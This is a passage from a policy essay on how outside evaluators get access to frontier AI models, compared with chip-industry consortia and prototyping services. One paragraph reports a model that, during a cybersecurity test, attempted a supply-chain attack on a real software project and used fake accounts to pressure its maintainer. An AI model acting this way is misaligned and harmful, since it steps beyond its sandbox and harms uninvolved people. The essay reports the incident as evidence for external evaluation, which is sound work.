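The pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn of problems they hadn't thought to ask about. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

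Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them and the partners are credible. But OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from that promise.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which lends some support to the claim that access will grow, though they have not settled the details.

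The dispute had sharpened by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training." That would be a serious restriction, because Apollo planned to assess claims about training, testing, internal use and the detection of harmful reasoning, and records from one part of training cannot show how a model behaved when employees later used it. Apollo has a commercial interest in deeper access, but also a reason to avoid a public quarrel with a company it hopes to keep evaluating.

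EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded assessor's work is particularly hard to repeat, because a second team would need to work in the same offices, see the same records and have the same conversations.

### A standard for working conditions

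OpenAI is only partly right that standards are missing. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that evaluate AI systems. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations in general, including the evaluator's independence, access, and how openly it can report its methods and findings.

A common standard lets readers compare arrangements that companies would otherwise each describe favorably. Transluce's pilot looks strong on financial independence, since OpenAI does not pay for the work. Its weak points are OpenAI's control over additional access and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Readers who saw these facts in a standard form would know to trust the report more on released models than on OpenAI's work as a whole.

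AEF-1 cannot compel a company to offer better terms. Until now companies have mostly negotiated terms case by case, and for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* each participating company approved what nonpublic information about it METR could disclose. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all refused terms below AEF-1's minimum. That is difficult while they compete for a few places, because a company can give the work to whoever accepts the weakest terms.

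### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

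The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record does not show which account is right. A company must be able to enforce its confidentiality rules, and an employee can break them while doing legitimate safety work. Either way, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less. Written rules on what employees may disclose, agreed with the evaluator beforehand, would protect the company and its employees better than a general duty of confidentiality.

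California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators, so an employee who speaks to one may have to rely on the company's own policies for protection.

### Researchers without a contract

Most outside researchers use AI companies' models under the same terms of service as every other customer. OpenAI's December 2024 terms, for example, did not allow users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations." Testing a safeguard requires trying to get past it, so the rule, read literally, forbids honest tests as well as attacks. The same terms barred customers from using the model's output to develop competing models, which could be a problem for a researcher who trains a small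 model on that output to study how a behavior spreads.

Companies rarely sue researchers, but they can easily close a researcher's account. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, was testing whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. It did, and the company banned Southen. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the results anyway, but a researcher who loses an account halfway through a study may have nothing to publish. TechInsights did not face this risk when it examined Huawei's phone, because neither Huawei nor SMIC could take the chip back.

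In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A company offering a legal safe harbor would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbor would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

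The main objection is that malicious users would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, or could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. A company could also judge researchers by their conduct, including whether they reported a flaw promptly and avoided harming other users. Companies can judge some of this conduct only after the test, so honest researchers would still need the fast appeals that Harrington and Vermeulen recommended.

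Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law against people doing good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent companies from closing researchers' accounts or suing them. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' terms of service and not from the copyright rule under review. Companies could remove those obstacles by changing their terms.

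A safe harbor is easy for a company to offer because it requires no special copy of the model and no staff to supervise visitors. It also leaves researchers free to publish without the company's approval, but it protects only the access they already have.

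## Industry consortia and research shared by rivals

Rival chipmakers have made commitments to one another by paying into organizations that do or fund research for all of them, whereas a safe harbor is one company's promise to its own users. The table compares SEMATECH in its early years, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) in 2011, and the joint programs of the Belgian institute imec in 2013.

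| | SEMATECH | SRC | imec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US-owned chipmakers | Mostly large chip companies, with government agencies in some programs | Chipmakers, chip designers and their suppliers |
| Fees | 1% of chip sales, from $1 million to $15 million a year | Different for each program | An entrance fee and a yearly fee |
| Agenda | Members, with the largest reputedly having more say | Members, with one vote each | imec, after talking to companies and universities |
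| Results | Members got them first | The university owns them and every member gets a free license | Shared, restricted or exclusive, depending on who made and paid for them |
| Universities | Money for some research centers | Research money, industry contacts and jobs for students | Money and equipment for doctoral students |

### SEMATECH changes its plan

In the mid-1980s, American chipmakers were losing sales to Japanese rivals. Charles Sporck, who ran National Semiconductor, spent so much time lobbying for a joint response that the company nearly failed, a former SEMATECH chief executive told MIT Technology Review (2011). The lobbying led DARPA to give the SEMATECH consortium $100 million a year for five years, which its members matched.

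*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) points out that SEMATECH's dues favored large companies. A firm with $50 million in chip sales paid the minimum of $1 million, or 2% of sales, while one with $5 billion paid the maximum of $15 million, or 0.3%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues, or spare their best engineers for a year or more. About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from members for six to 30 months. Several members' executives said technology spread most easily through this personal contact.

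Foreign companies could not join SEMATECH, which turned away at least one Japanese applicant in 1988. Irwin and Klenow say it was Hitachi's American subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, say it was NEC.

SEMATECH's members had planned to develop the next generation of manufacturing technology together. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, concluded that this proved hard, and that SEMATECH turned instead to generic technology and equipment suppliers. The change probably made cooperation easier, because chipmakers compete on their manufacturing processes but all want better equipment. SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991.

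At first, an equipment maker that took SEMATECH's help could not sell the resulting machine to nonmembers for a year. Equipment makers and nonmembers objected fiercely, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991, though members kept an option to get new machines six to nine months before anyone else. SEMATECH also dropped a rule that gave members two years' exclusive use of its research.

LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992 and Harris left in 1993, complaining that it had strayed from developing advanced processes into giving cash to equipment companies. Members had to give two years' notice before leaving, so a dispute could not immediately cut off the consortium's income.

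### SRC's licenses for university research

Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) contracts research out to universities and does none itself. Its *AMTech Comments* (2011), a submission to NIST, describes the process. Experts from the member companies agree on a list of research needs, and universities send proposals. The members choose among them, aiming for full consensus, and SRC's staff manage the contracts. Projects usually last three years, roughly the time a doctoral student needs.

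Companies pay a smaller share of research costs when the benefits are further away. In 2011 they provided almost all the money for research that might pay off in three to five years, 50–60% for research five to ten years from paying off, and 15–30% for anything beyond ten. Government funded much of the rest. SRC explained that companies would probably not join the longest-term program if it cost them more, and would not take it seriously if it cost them nothing.

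A university owns whatever its researchers invent alone, and every member of the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) gets a free, nonexclusive license. If a member's employee is a co-inventor, the university and that company jointly own the invention, and the other members still get their licenses. SRC once had a membership category for small businesses but dropped it because those businesses wanted research with quicker, narrower uses.

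The terms can hurt a professor who wants to start a company. MIT's *SRC Guidance to Faculty Considering Applying for SRC Funding* (2023) warns that the license can extend to a researcher's earlier inventions if the project uses them. A researcher who fails to list such an invention before the contract begins gives SRC and all its members free use of it. Investors in start-ups generally want exclusive rights, so MIT urges faculty to propose projects that don't need their earlier inventions.

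Researchers must also send SRC every paper, poster or slide deck at least 60 days before making it public. SRC can then delay publication for another 30 days to remove confidential information or file a patent application. This process is slow, but the delay has a time limit and a stated purpose.

### One result with several owners at imec

The Flemish government founded imec in 1984. *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems* (Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, 2013), two of whose authors worked at imec, reports that public grants fell from more than 90% of imec's income at first to 15% in 2011. Imec has its own laboratories but doesn't compete with its partners in selling chips, so they are willing to discuss their plans with it.

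Each partner signs its own contract with imec. SEMATECH's members had to reach a consensus, whereas imec can design a program, sign up a few important partners and start work while others are still deciding. But imec bears the whole risk if too few companies join. Imec's program on stacking chips had 34 partners. Suppliers provided 14% of the money, public funds 2%, and chipmakers, chip designers and other partners 84%.

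An invented example shows how imec's intellectual property rules work. A university sends a doctoral student to imec under an agreement that gives imec the rights to inventions made in its laboratory. The student discovers why the copper connections between stacked chips crack the silicon, and imec patents a way to detect the problem. imec then opens a program on stacked chips. Chipmaker A and machine maker B pay to join and send engineers, who work with the student and imec's staff to develop a method of laying the copper without cracking the silicon.

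| Result | imec's label | Owner | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's earlier invention | Background | imec | Partners in the program |
| The new method | R1 | imec, A and B | The owners freely, and other partners under licenses that fit their needs |
| Data on how well B's machine performs | R1* | imec and B | B, but not rival machine makers |
| An improvement that imec's staff make alone | R0 | imec | Partners, under license |
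| A version for A's own wafers, at A's expense | R2 | A | A alone |

The university owns no part of the new method, although its student helped to invent it. The university gets a thesis, the use of expensive equipment and probably a paper or two. The real program had produced 74 papers and 13 patent applications by 2013. Under a different agreement, the university could keep a share of the method, but imec would then need at least the right to sublicense that share before it could promise the method to the other partners.

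The rules let A and B cooperate and both use the method without revealing the weaknesses of B's machine to B's competitors or giving A's competitors the version for A's wafers.

### Why the studies of SEMATECH disagree

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending. If companies joined to commit one another to research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to the others, their total spending should rise. It should fall if they joined to avoid paying separately for the same work.

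A simplified version of their model shows how large the saving could be. If 14 equal companies each contribute 1% of their sales and the government doubles the total, the pool equals 28% of one company's sales. Let θ be the value to a member of a pooled dollar compared with a dollar of its own research. Each member gets research worth 28θ% of its sales for a payment of 1%, so it can learn as much as before while cutting its total research spending by:

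(28θ − 1)% of sales

Irwin and Klenow studied SEMATECH's effect on research spending using financial data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 firms, six of them members. Nonmembers' average research spending rose from 7.4% of sales before 1988 to 11.3% afterwards, while members' rose only from 10.5% to 11.4%. After allowing for differences between firms and years, they estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points on the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion comes to about $300 million a year.

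In the simplified model, a cut of 1.4 points implies a θ of about 0.086, meaning each pooled dollar was worth less than nine cents to any one member. Joining still paid because the pool was so large. It would have paid even without the government's half, since 14 × 1% × 0.086 is about 1.2%, more than the 1% each member put in. Irwin and Klenow argued that this kind of sharing does not justify a subsidy, because companies have enough reason to do it anyway.

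Flamm and Wang found serious errors in the study. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. The published results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were swapped. When they reran the analysis on the original data, one estimated reduction fell from about 1 percentage point to 0.01. After adding more firms and five more years of data, they still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but the estimates were very uncertain.

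They also argued that lower spending is weak evidence of whether a subsidy was justified, because sharing can increase research too. Suppose two companies need the same preliminary research, costing $60 million, before each can spend $30 million on its own product, which will earn $80 million. Alone, each would spend $90 million to earn $80 million, so neither begins. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million, so both go ahead and total research spending rises from nothing to $120 million.

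In *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, Link et al. (1996) calculated members' rate of return on their investment in a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a company should have joined, but it leaves out unfinished projects and benefits to non-members. A SEMATECH strategist later claimed a much higher return for members, 540% a year, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*.

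Much of the disagreement about SEMATECH comes from judging it against different goals. Grindley and colleagues compared it with its original plan, which SEMATECH largely abandoned. Link et al. looked at members' returns, and Irwin and Klenow looked at members' spending. Politicians cared most about the recovery of the American chip industry. SEMATECH's effect on that recovery is the hardest to measure because the dollar fell, the United States made a chip trade agreement with Japan, and demand shifted from memory chips toward microprocessors at about the same time.

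The most convincing evidence that the consortium was valuable to its members is that they kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This does not show that taxpayers got a good return.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

The nearest AI equivalent of these consortia is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and in March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It is also writing a common framework for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It is taking public comments on the draft until December 21, 2026.

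The companies share these problems. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's, and none of them gains much by letting a criminal misuse a rival's model.

The Forum's members also help fund outside research. Its four founders and several philanthropists set up a fund of just over $10 million in October 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. In December 2025 the fund announced a second group of grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). By comparison, if six AI companies each paid SEMATECH's maximum dues of $15 million, they would raise $90 million a year, without adjusting for inflation.

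Control of the fund has also moved closer to the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund itself since then. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

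SRC's members also choose projects, but research on a new transistor seldom embarrasses them, while a study of how often commercial models deceive their users might embarrass every company that paid for it. Nothing suggests that the Forum has rejected such a proposal, but applicants may avoid submitting one.

### Two rivals test each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. They tested only public models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and left out GPT-5. VentureBeat reported that both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's researchers used the public API. Anthropic's researchers skipped o3-pro because it did not suit their testing software.

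The companies said they wanted to know what the models might do in difficult, artificial situations, not how often such situations occur. Anthropic gave a good reason for comparing findings: a tester has so many choices in designing these scenarios that "no single research team can explore the full space."

Some of Anthropic's results favored OpenAI. It found o3 better aligned than Opus 4, but thought GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked more worrying than either Claude model.

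Each company had something the other wanted, and each could retaliate if treated unfairly. This makes an exchange between rivals easy to arrange and fairly stable. Such an exchange is a poor template for a university or a nonprofit, which has no frontier model to offer in return. The two companies might also be lenient with each other, since both would suffer if the public lost confidence in AI.

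### METR's terms with four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further when they took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed how each company used AI internally, so the work did not depend on a model's release date. The terms were as follows:

- **Access:** each company let METR use its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. It also supplied nonpublic information about the models' abilities, its monitoring and its pace of progress.
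- **Private reports:** METR wrote a separate report for each company.
- **Redactions:** each company decided which of its nonpublic information METR could publish, and could require METR to remove or anonymize the rest. METR said so in the public report only where it judged a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- **Conclusions:** no company had a right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.
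- **Exit:** a company could leave without any announcement at any time before it approved the release of its information.

Majewski (2004), in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, found that direct competitors are more likely than other partners to hand their joint research to an outsider, which often keeps know-how from passing between them. As a similar outsider, METR could compare four companies' internal records without any company having to show its own to the other three.

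METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. Companies could leave without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a missing large developer refused, left or was never invited. METR also needs good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

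METR could easily name the participants at the start and announce any departure, even without giving a reason. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argued that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. Doing these assessments on a fixed schedule would also make absences easier to notice.

### Which safety problems do rivals share?

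SEMATECH's members cooperated best on machines that all of them would buy, and SRC's members on research that was years away from a product. People in the industry call such work precompetitive. Some AI safety research fits this description well, including test methods, defenses against theft, and software for studying a model's internals. For example, a better test of whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge helps every company, and owning the test does not attract customers.

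Alignment methods are less suited to this kind of sharing. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so the company that invents it may want to keep it to itself. The companies could use an exclusivity period, as SEMATECH did, but a two-year delay would be very long in AI. A head start of a few weeks might be enough to reward the inventor.

Even when companies share a method, they may not use it equally. Suppose a monitor catches more misbehavior if it reads every step an AI agent takes, but reading them all makes the agent 10% more expensive to run. The companies can develop the monitor together, but each still has to decide whether to pay the extra 10%, and any company that refuses can undercut the others.

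SEMATECH is only a limited precedent for cooperation on long-term problems. According to the abstract of a National Science Foundation award on Grantome, it mostly helped chipmakers work with their suppliers on projects of one to three years, and is not an example of long-term research among direct rivals. SRC is a better precedent, but it relied on government money for much of its longest-term research.

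Under imec's rules, partners share general findings but restrict data on individual companies' products. In outside scrutiny of AI, those restricted data are often what the public most needs. An AI consortium that copied imec's rules could develop excellent tests but keep every company's scores secret.

### Paying for scrutiny of the members

The nuclear industry has a similar consortium, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American plant operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its inspection teams include staff from other members' plants. The operators have a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could cause all of them to be closed. But the institute keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, and a federal regulator and an insurer back it. AI companies could set up a similar institute to help one another improve, but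 outsiders would learn little about any one company.

The companies would have to give up control of the money that funds scrutiny if the public is to read the results. As at SEMATECH, each could pay a fixed share of its revenue into a pool and agree to give two years' notice before leaving. A board with no company members would choose the evaluators and the subjects. An evaluator that gets $5 million a year directly from each of four companies could lose a quarter of its income at the next renewal if it offends one. If the pool funded it instead, it would lose nothing for at least two years, and even then the company could not single it out.

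The Semiconductor Research Corporation's experience suggests that companies are less willing to pay when they expect less benefit, and few expect to benefit from unwelcome findings about themselves. Philanthropists or governments would therefore probably have to provide much of the money. Pooled funding also can't guarantee access, because a company could pay its dues and still refuse to let evaluators see a model. Members would have to commit to a minimum level of access, with any refusal made public.

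### What competition law allows

Competitors that cooperate risk breaking antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave research consortia in the United States partial protection, as Flamm and Wang note. The act requires courts to weigh a joint project's benefits against any harm to competition, instead of treating the project as automatically illegal. If the members have notified the government and lose a lawsuit, they generally pay actual damages rather than triple damages.

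The protection covers research, but not exchanges of information about prices, sales or costs that the research does not reasonably require. A shared library of jailbreaks and a jointly funded study of lie detectors are therefore fairly safe. An agreement that no member will release a model before a certain date is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

A safety motive may not be enough to justify an agreement among rivals. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept this as a defense.

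Evaluators also compete with one another, so if they all refused to work on terms below AEF-1, the refusal could count as a boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against court-appointed lawyers in Washington who had together stopped taking cases until the city raised their fees. A refusal over publication rights is easier to defend than one over pay, but it still carries some risk. Evaluators could reduce that risk by each deciding independently whether to insist on the standard.

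## Why providers take part, and how programs end

AI companies may all refuse an evaluator that insists on good terms, because they rarely have to admit outsiders. Foundries had no duty to accept university designs either, but they did so because the work brought them money or other benefits. The programs lasted as long as someone funded them.

### What a foundry gains from university users

A university order earns a foundry little, but it can lead to larger ones. Moving a design made with one foundry's kit to another foundry requires expensive rework, so a start-up that grows out of a university project tends to stay with the foundry that made its prototype. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foundry earns $5,000 on each university design, and one design in 200 leads to a company whose later orders bring the foundry $10 million in profit. Each university design would then bring in an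 average of $50,000 in later profit, on top of the initial $5,000.

Foundries also want more people who can design chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics estimated in 2023 that 67,000 new American chip jobs, from technicians to engineers, could go unfilled by 2030. TSMC presented its University FinFET Program as a way to develop design talent. But a single foundry has only a weak reason to pay for training, because the graduates may work for a rival's customers. The industry as a whole gains more, which helps explain why companies and governments share the cost.

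Fab owners are most willing to take small orders when business is slow, since an idle fab costs them nearly as much as a busy one. Public money made these orders even more attractive, because most of what the agencies paid MOSIS went to its suppliers.

Even so, some companies objected to the program. According to the Good Science Project, people in industry were annoyed that researchers got free access to resources that Texas Instruments, Intel and IBM had to pay for, and might then start competing companies. It also cites an oral history in which Robert Kahn, a former head of DARPA's computing office, discusses industry's initial reluctance to provide factory capacity.

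The complaint about competitors had some basis, though the Good Science Project does not take it very seriously. MIPS, which grew out of Stanford's processor research, went on to compete with Intel. Companies that sold their own chips had reason to worry about such competitors, while a foundry without its own products, like TSMC, could only gain from new chip companies.

### What an AI company gains from outside research

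The frontier AI companies are in Intel's position because they all sell their own products. Their incentives come closest to a foundry's when outsiders use a model as a tool. Students who learn to work with Claude may later ask their employers to buy it, and the students' requests help fill servers.

A company that lets outsiders study its model hopes for credibility and early warning of faults. A favorable report from an independent evaluator can reassure customers and regulators in a way the company's own tests cannot. The evaluator may also find a fault before it becomes expensive to fix.

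An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 shows how one event can bring both early warning and bad publicity. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that during cybersecurity tests, models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests, though nobody was harmed. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. The model submitted the code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

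Anthropic learned about a serious failure and analyzed the model's behavior itself. The public also learned about the failure, from a report that named the model. The incident also gives companies a defensible reason to be cautious, because the institute's test environment failed to contain the model. The institute has since improved its isolation and monitoring.

Outside testing also requires staff to support the evaluators and may leak secrets, and a month of testing before release can let a rival reach customers first. A foundry faces few of these problems, since a failed student chip rarely damages its reputation or delays its other orders.

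Under these incentives, the companies that need scrutiny least have the most reason to take part. Suppose a good report is worth $50 million to a company, a bad one costs it $100 million, and taking part costs $5 million in staff time and delay. The table leaves out the value of early warning.

| Chance of a good report | Expected gain from taking part |
|---|---|
| 90% | $30 million |
| 60% | −$15 million |
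| 30% | −$60 million |

Only the company with a 90% chance would volunteer. If customers withdrew $25 million of business from any company that refused, the company with a 60% chance would also join, since joining would lose it only $15 million. The third company would still refuse unless refusing cost it more than $60 million.

In theory, pressure from customers could lead every provider to take part. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, every seller with something better to report has a reason to disclose it. This works only if buyers know the seller could have disclosed. Readers of METR's report on four companies didn't know that about any absent company, so they had no good basis for assuming the worst about it.

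### MOSIS after DARPA

DARPA had doubts about MOSIS because the agency prefers risky research with a clear end, and MOSIS had become a reliable service that researchers would always need. Investors were unlikely to take it over, so the government moved it to a more conventional part of the defense budget. Defense Department and National Science Foundation funding ended in 1998, according to the Good Science Project.

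MOSIS survived because it had found other customers. A sudden end to public funding in the 1980s would probably have closed it, but fees from large companies later helped support it. Those fees also paid for free chips for classes until 2020, so teachers depended on this income without a contract that guaranteed it.

The service returned to public support as MOSIS 2.0. Lee writes in *MOSIS 2.0's First Year* that work on it began in late 2023 within California DREAMS, a group led by the University of Southern California. California DREAMS is one of eight regional hubs in the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons program, which has about $2 billion for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. MOSIS 2.0 accepted its first outside customers in the summer of 2024.

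Besides sharing wafers, the new service links seven university laboratories and three defense companies' fabs, so if a machine breaks down at one site, another site can do the work. The members also have a common legal framework. When the defense company Northrop Grumman tested a chip patterning process at a university laboratory, the project took two weeks. Lee reports that the agreements and preparation alone would normally have taken months.

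In July 2026 MOSIS 2.0 signed an agreement with GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer. James (2026), in *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy*, explains that customers can start on a shared run and later order full production with their own masks. The arrangement serves the foundry's interest in future customers, because the intermediary helps turn successful prototypes into commercial orders at the same foundry.

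MOSIS 2.0 aims to support itself within a few years on annual revenue of $20 million. The old service's revenue peaked at about $10 million in 1996, or about $21 million in today's money, so MOSIS 2.0 would need to win back roughly the old level of business. Advanced masks now cost far more, and European and Asian services offer similar runs.

### Efabless and Natcast

Efabless, a California company, organized the free runs that Google paid for on SkyWater's process. It also sold places on other runs as chipIgnite, for about $10,000 per design. It closed in March 2025 after failing to raise more money, when customers such as Tiny Tapeout still had chips in production.

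Efabless's users found replacements within months. ChipFoundry, which former Efabless staff helped set up, revived chipIgnite and confirmed a run that September. Tiny Tapeout also used IHP's process in Germany. Tim Ansell, who had led Google's open-kit project, started wafer.space, which sells runs on an older GlobalFoundries process. SkyWater's kit has an irrevocable open license, so none of them needed Efabless's permission to use it, and SkyWater still had the factory. But the replacements could not restore the old prices, because those had depended partly on sponsors and investors.

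Natcast was a much larger project. The CHIPS Act of 2022 called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, and the Commerce Department chose Natcast, a new nonprofit, to run it with up to $7.4 billion. Natcast planned facilities in New York, California and Arizona, and a service to give researchers design tools, kits and places on shared runs. It came closest to the national center that academic chip designers had been asking for.

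The department signed the main award in January 2025, days before a new administration took office. In August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took back the money, arguing that the previous administration had set up Natcast unlawfully. Natcast laid off most of its staff, and the department gave responsibility for the center to the standards agency NIST.

| Program | What it depended on | How it ended | What users could turn to |
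|---|---|---|---|
| Free class chips at MOSIS | Profits from commercial customers | Ended in 2020 | Cheap SkyWater runs or an industry sponsor |
| Efabless | Investors, sponsors and customers' fees | Ran out of money in March 2025 | ChipFoundry, IHP and wafer.space |
| Natcast | One agreement with one department | Lost its federal money in August 2025 | Smaller services, including MOSIS 2.0 |

A bigger budget did not make a program last longer. Efabless's users recovered fairly quickly because Efabless did not own the process or the kit. Natcast had few users and no income of its own when the government withdrew its support, so it could not continue on a smaller scale as MOSIS had in 1998.

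### Britain loses its early access

In AI, access can end even faster, because nobody has to cut a budget first. The leading companies had voluntarily let the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release since soon after its creation in 2023. Kelly reported on September 9, 2026, that Anthropic had left the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had missed a round of Anthropic's pre-release tests. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

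On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute reportedly could not test these models either. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the decision to a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted to examine new models and make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official also said the reason was "because they're American companies."

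The security argument is reasonable for a model that can find unknown software flaws, since a short delay would give American agencies time to repair their systems. The argument is weaker for excluding a close ally's testers until after a public release, when anyone can use the model to look for the same flaws. The institute's tests could also have found problems that American officials missed.

The White House soon relented. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report in the Telegraph on October 11 that American developers could again give the institute early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the companies nor the White House immediately confirmed the change.

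The AI Security Institute has since published tests of OpenAI's latest models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated December 1, describes tests with the cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI therefore gave the institute much more access than ordinary customers get, though that alone does not prove that early access has fully resumed.

The companies had cooperated with the institute for years and stopped after a request from the US government, so their own goodwill may not have been the problem. The government was already influencing other decisions about access. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Voluntary access for a foreign evaluator thus needs the continuing consent of both the company and the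 US government.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

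The safety chapter requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. The company can skip this step if it shows that the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one. It can also skip it if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

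The code also covers the period after release, and these provisions are more useful to independent researchers. A company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market
- its chains of thought
- the version with the fewest safeguards

The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may not train its models on their tests without permission. It may not sue the evaluators it chooses or close their accounts for testing the model or publishing results, provided they follow rules on matters such as personal data and public safety. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Ordinary terms of service include neither this safe harbor nor a limit on publication delays.

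A university group can apply for this access but has no right to it, because the company sets the criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate. The exception for models at least as safe as earlier ones also applies here. The listed access is roughly AL1, with no guaranteed access to activations, gradients or fine-tuning. The act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model available only to American organizations, as Mythos 5.1 was at first, probably falls outside it.

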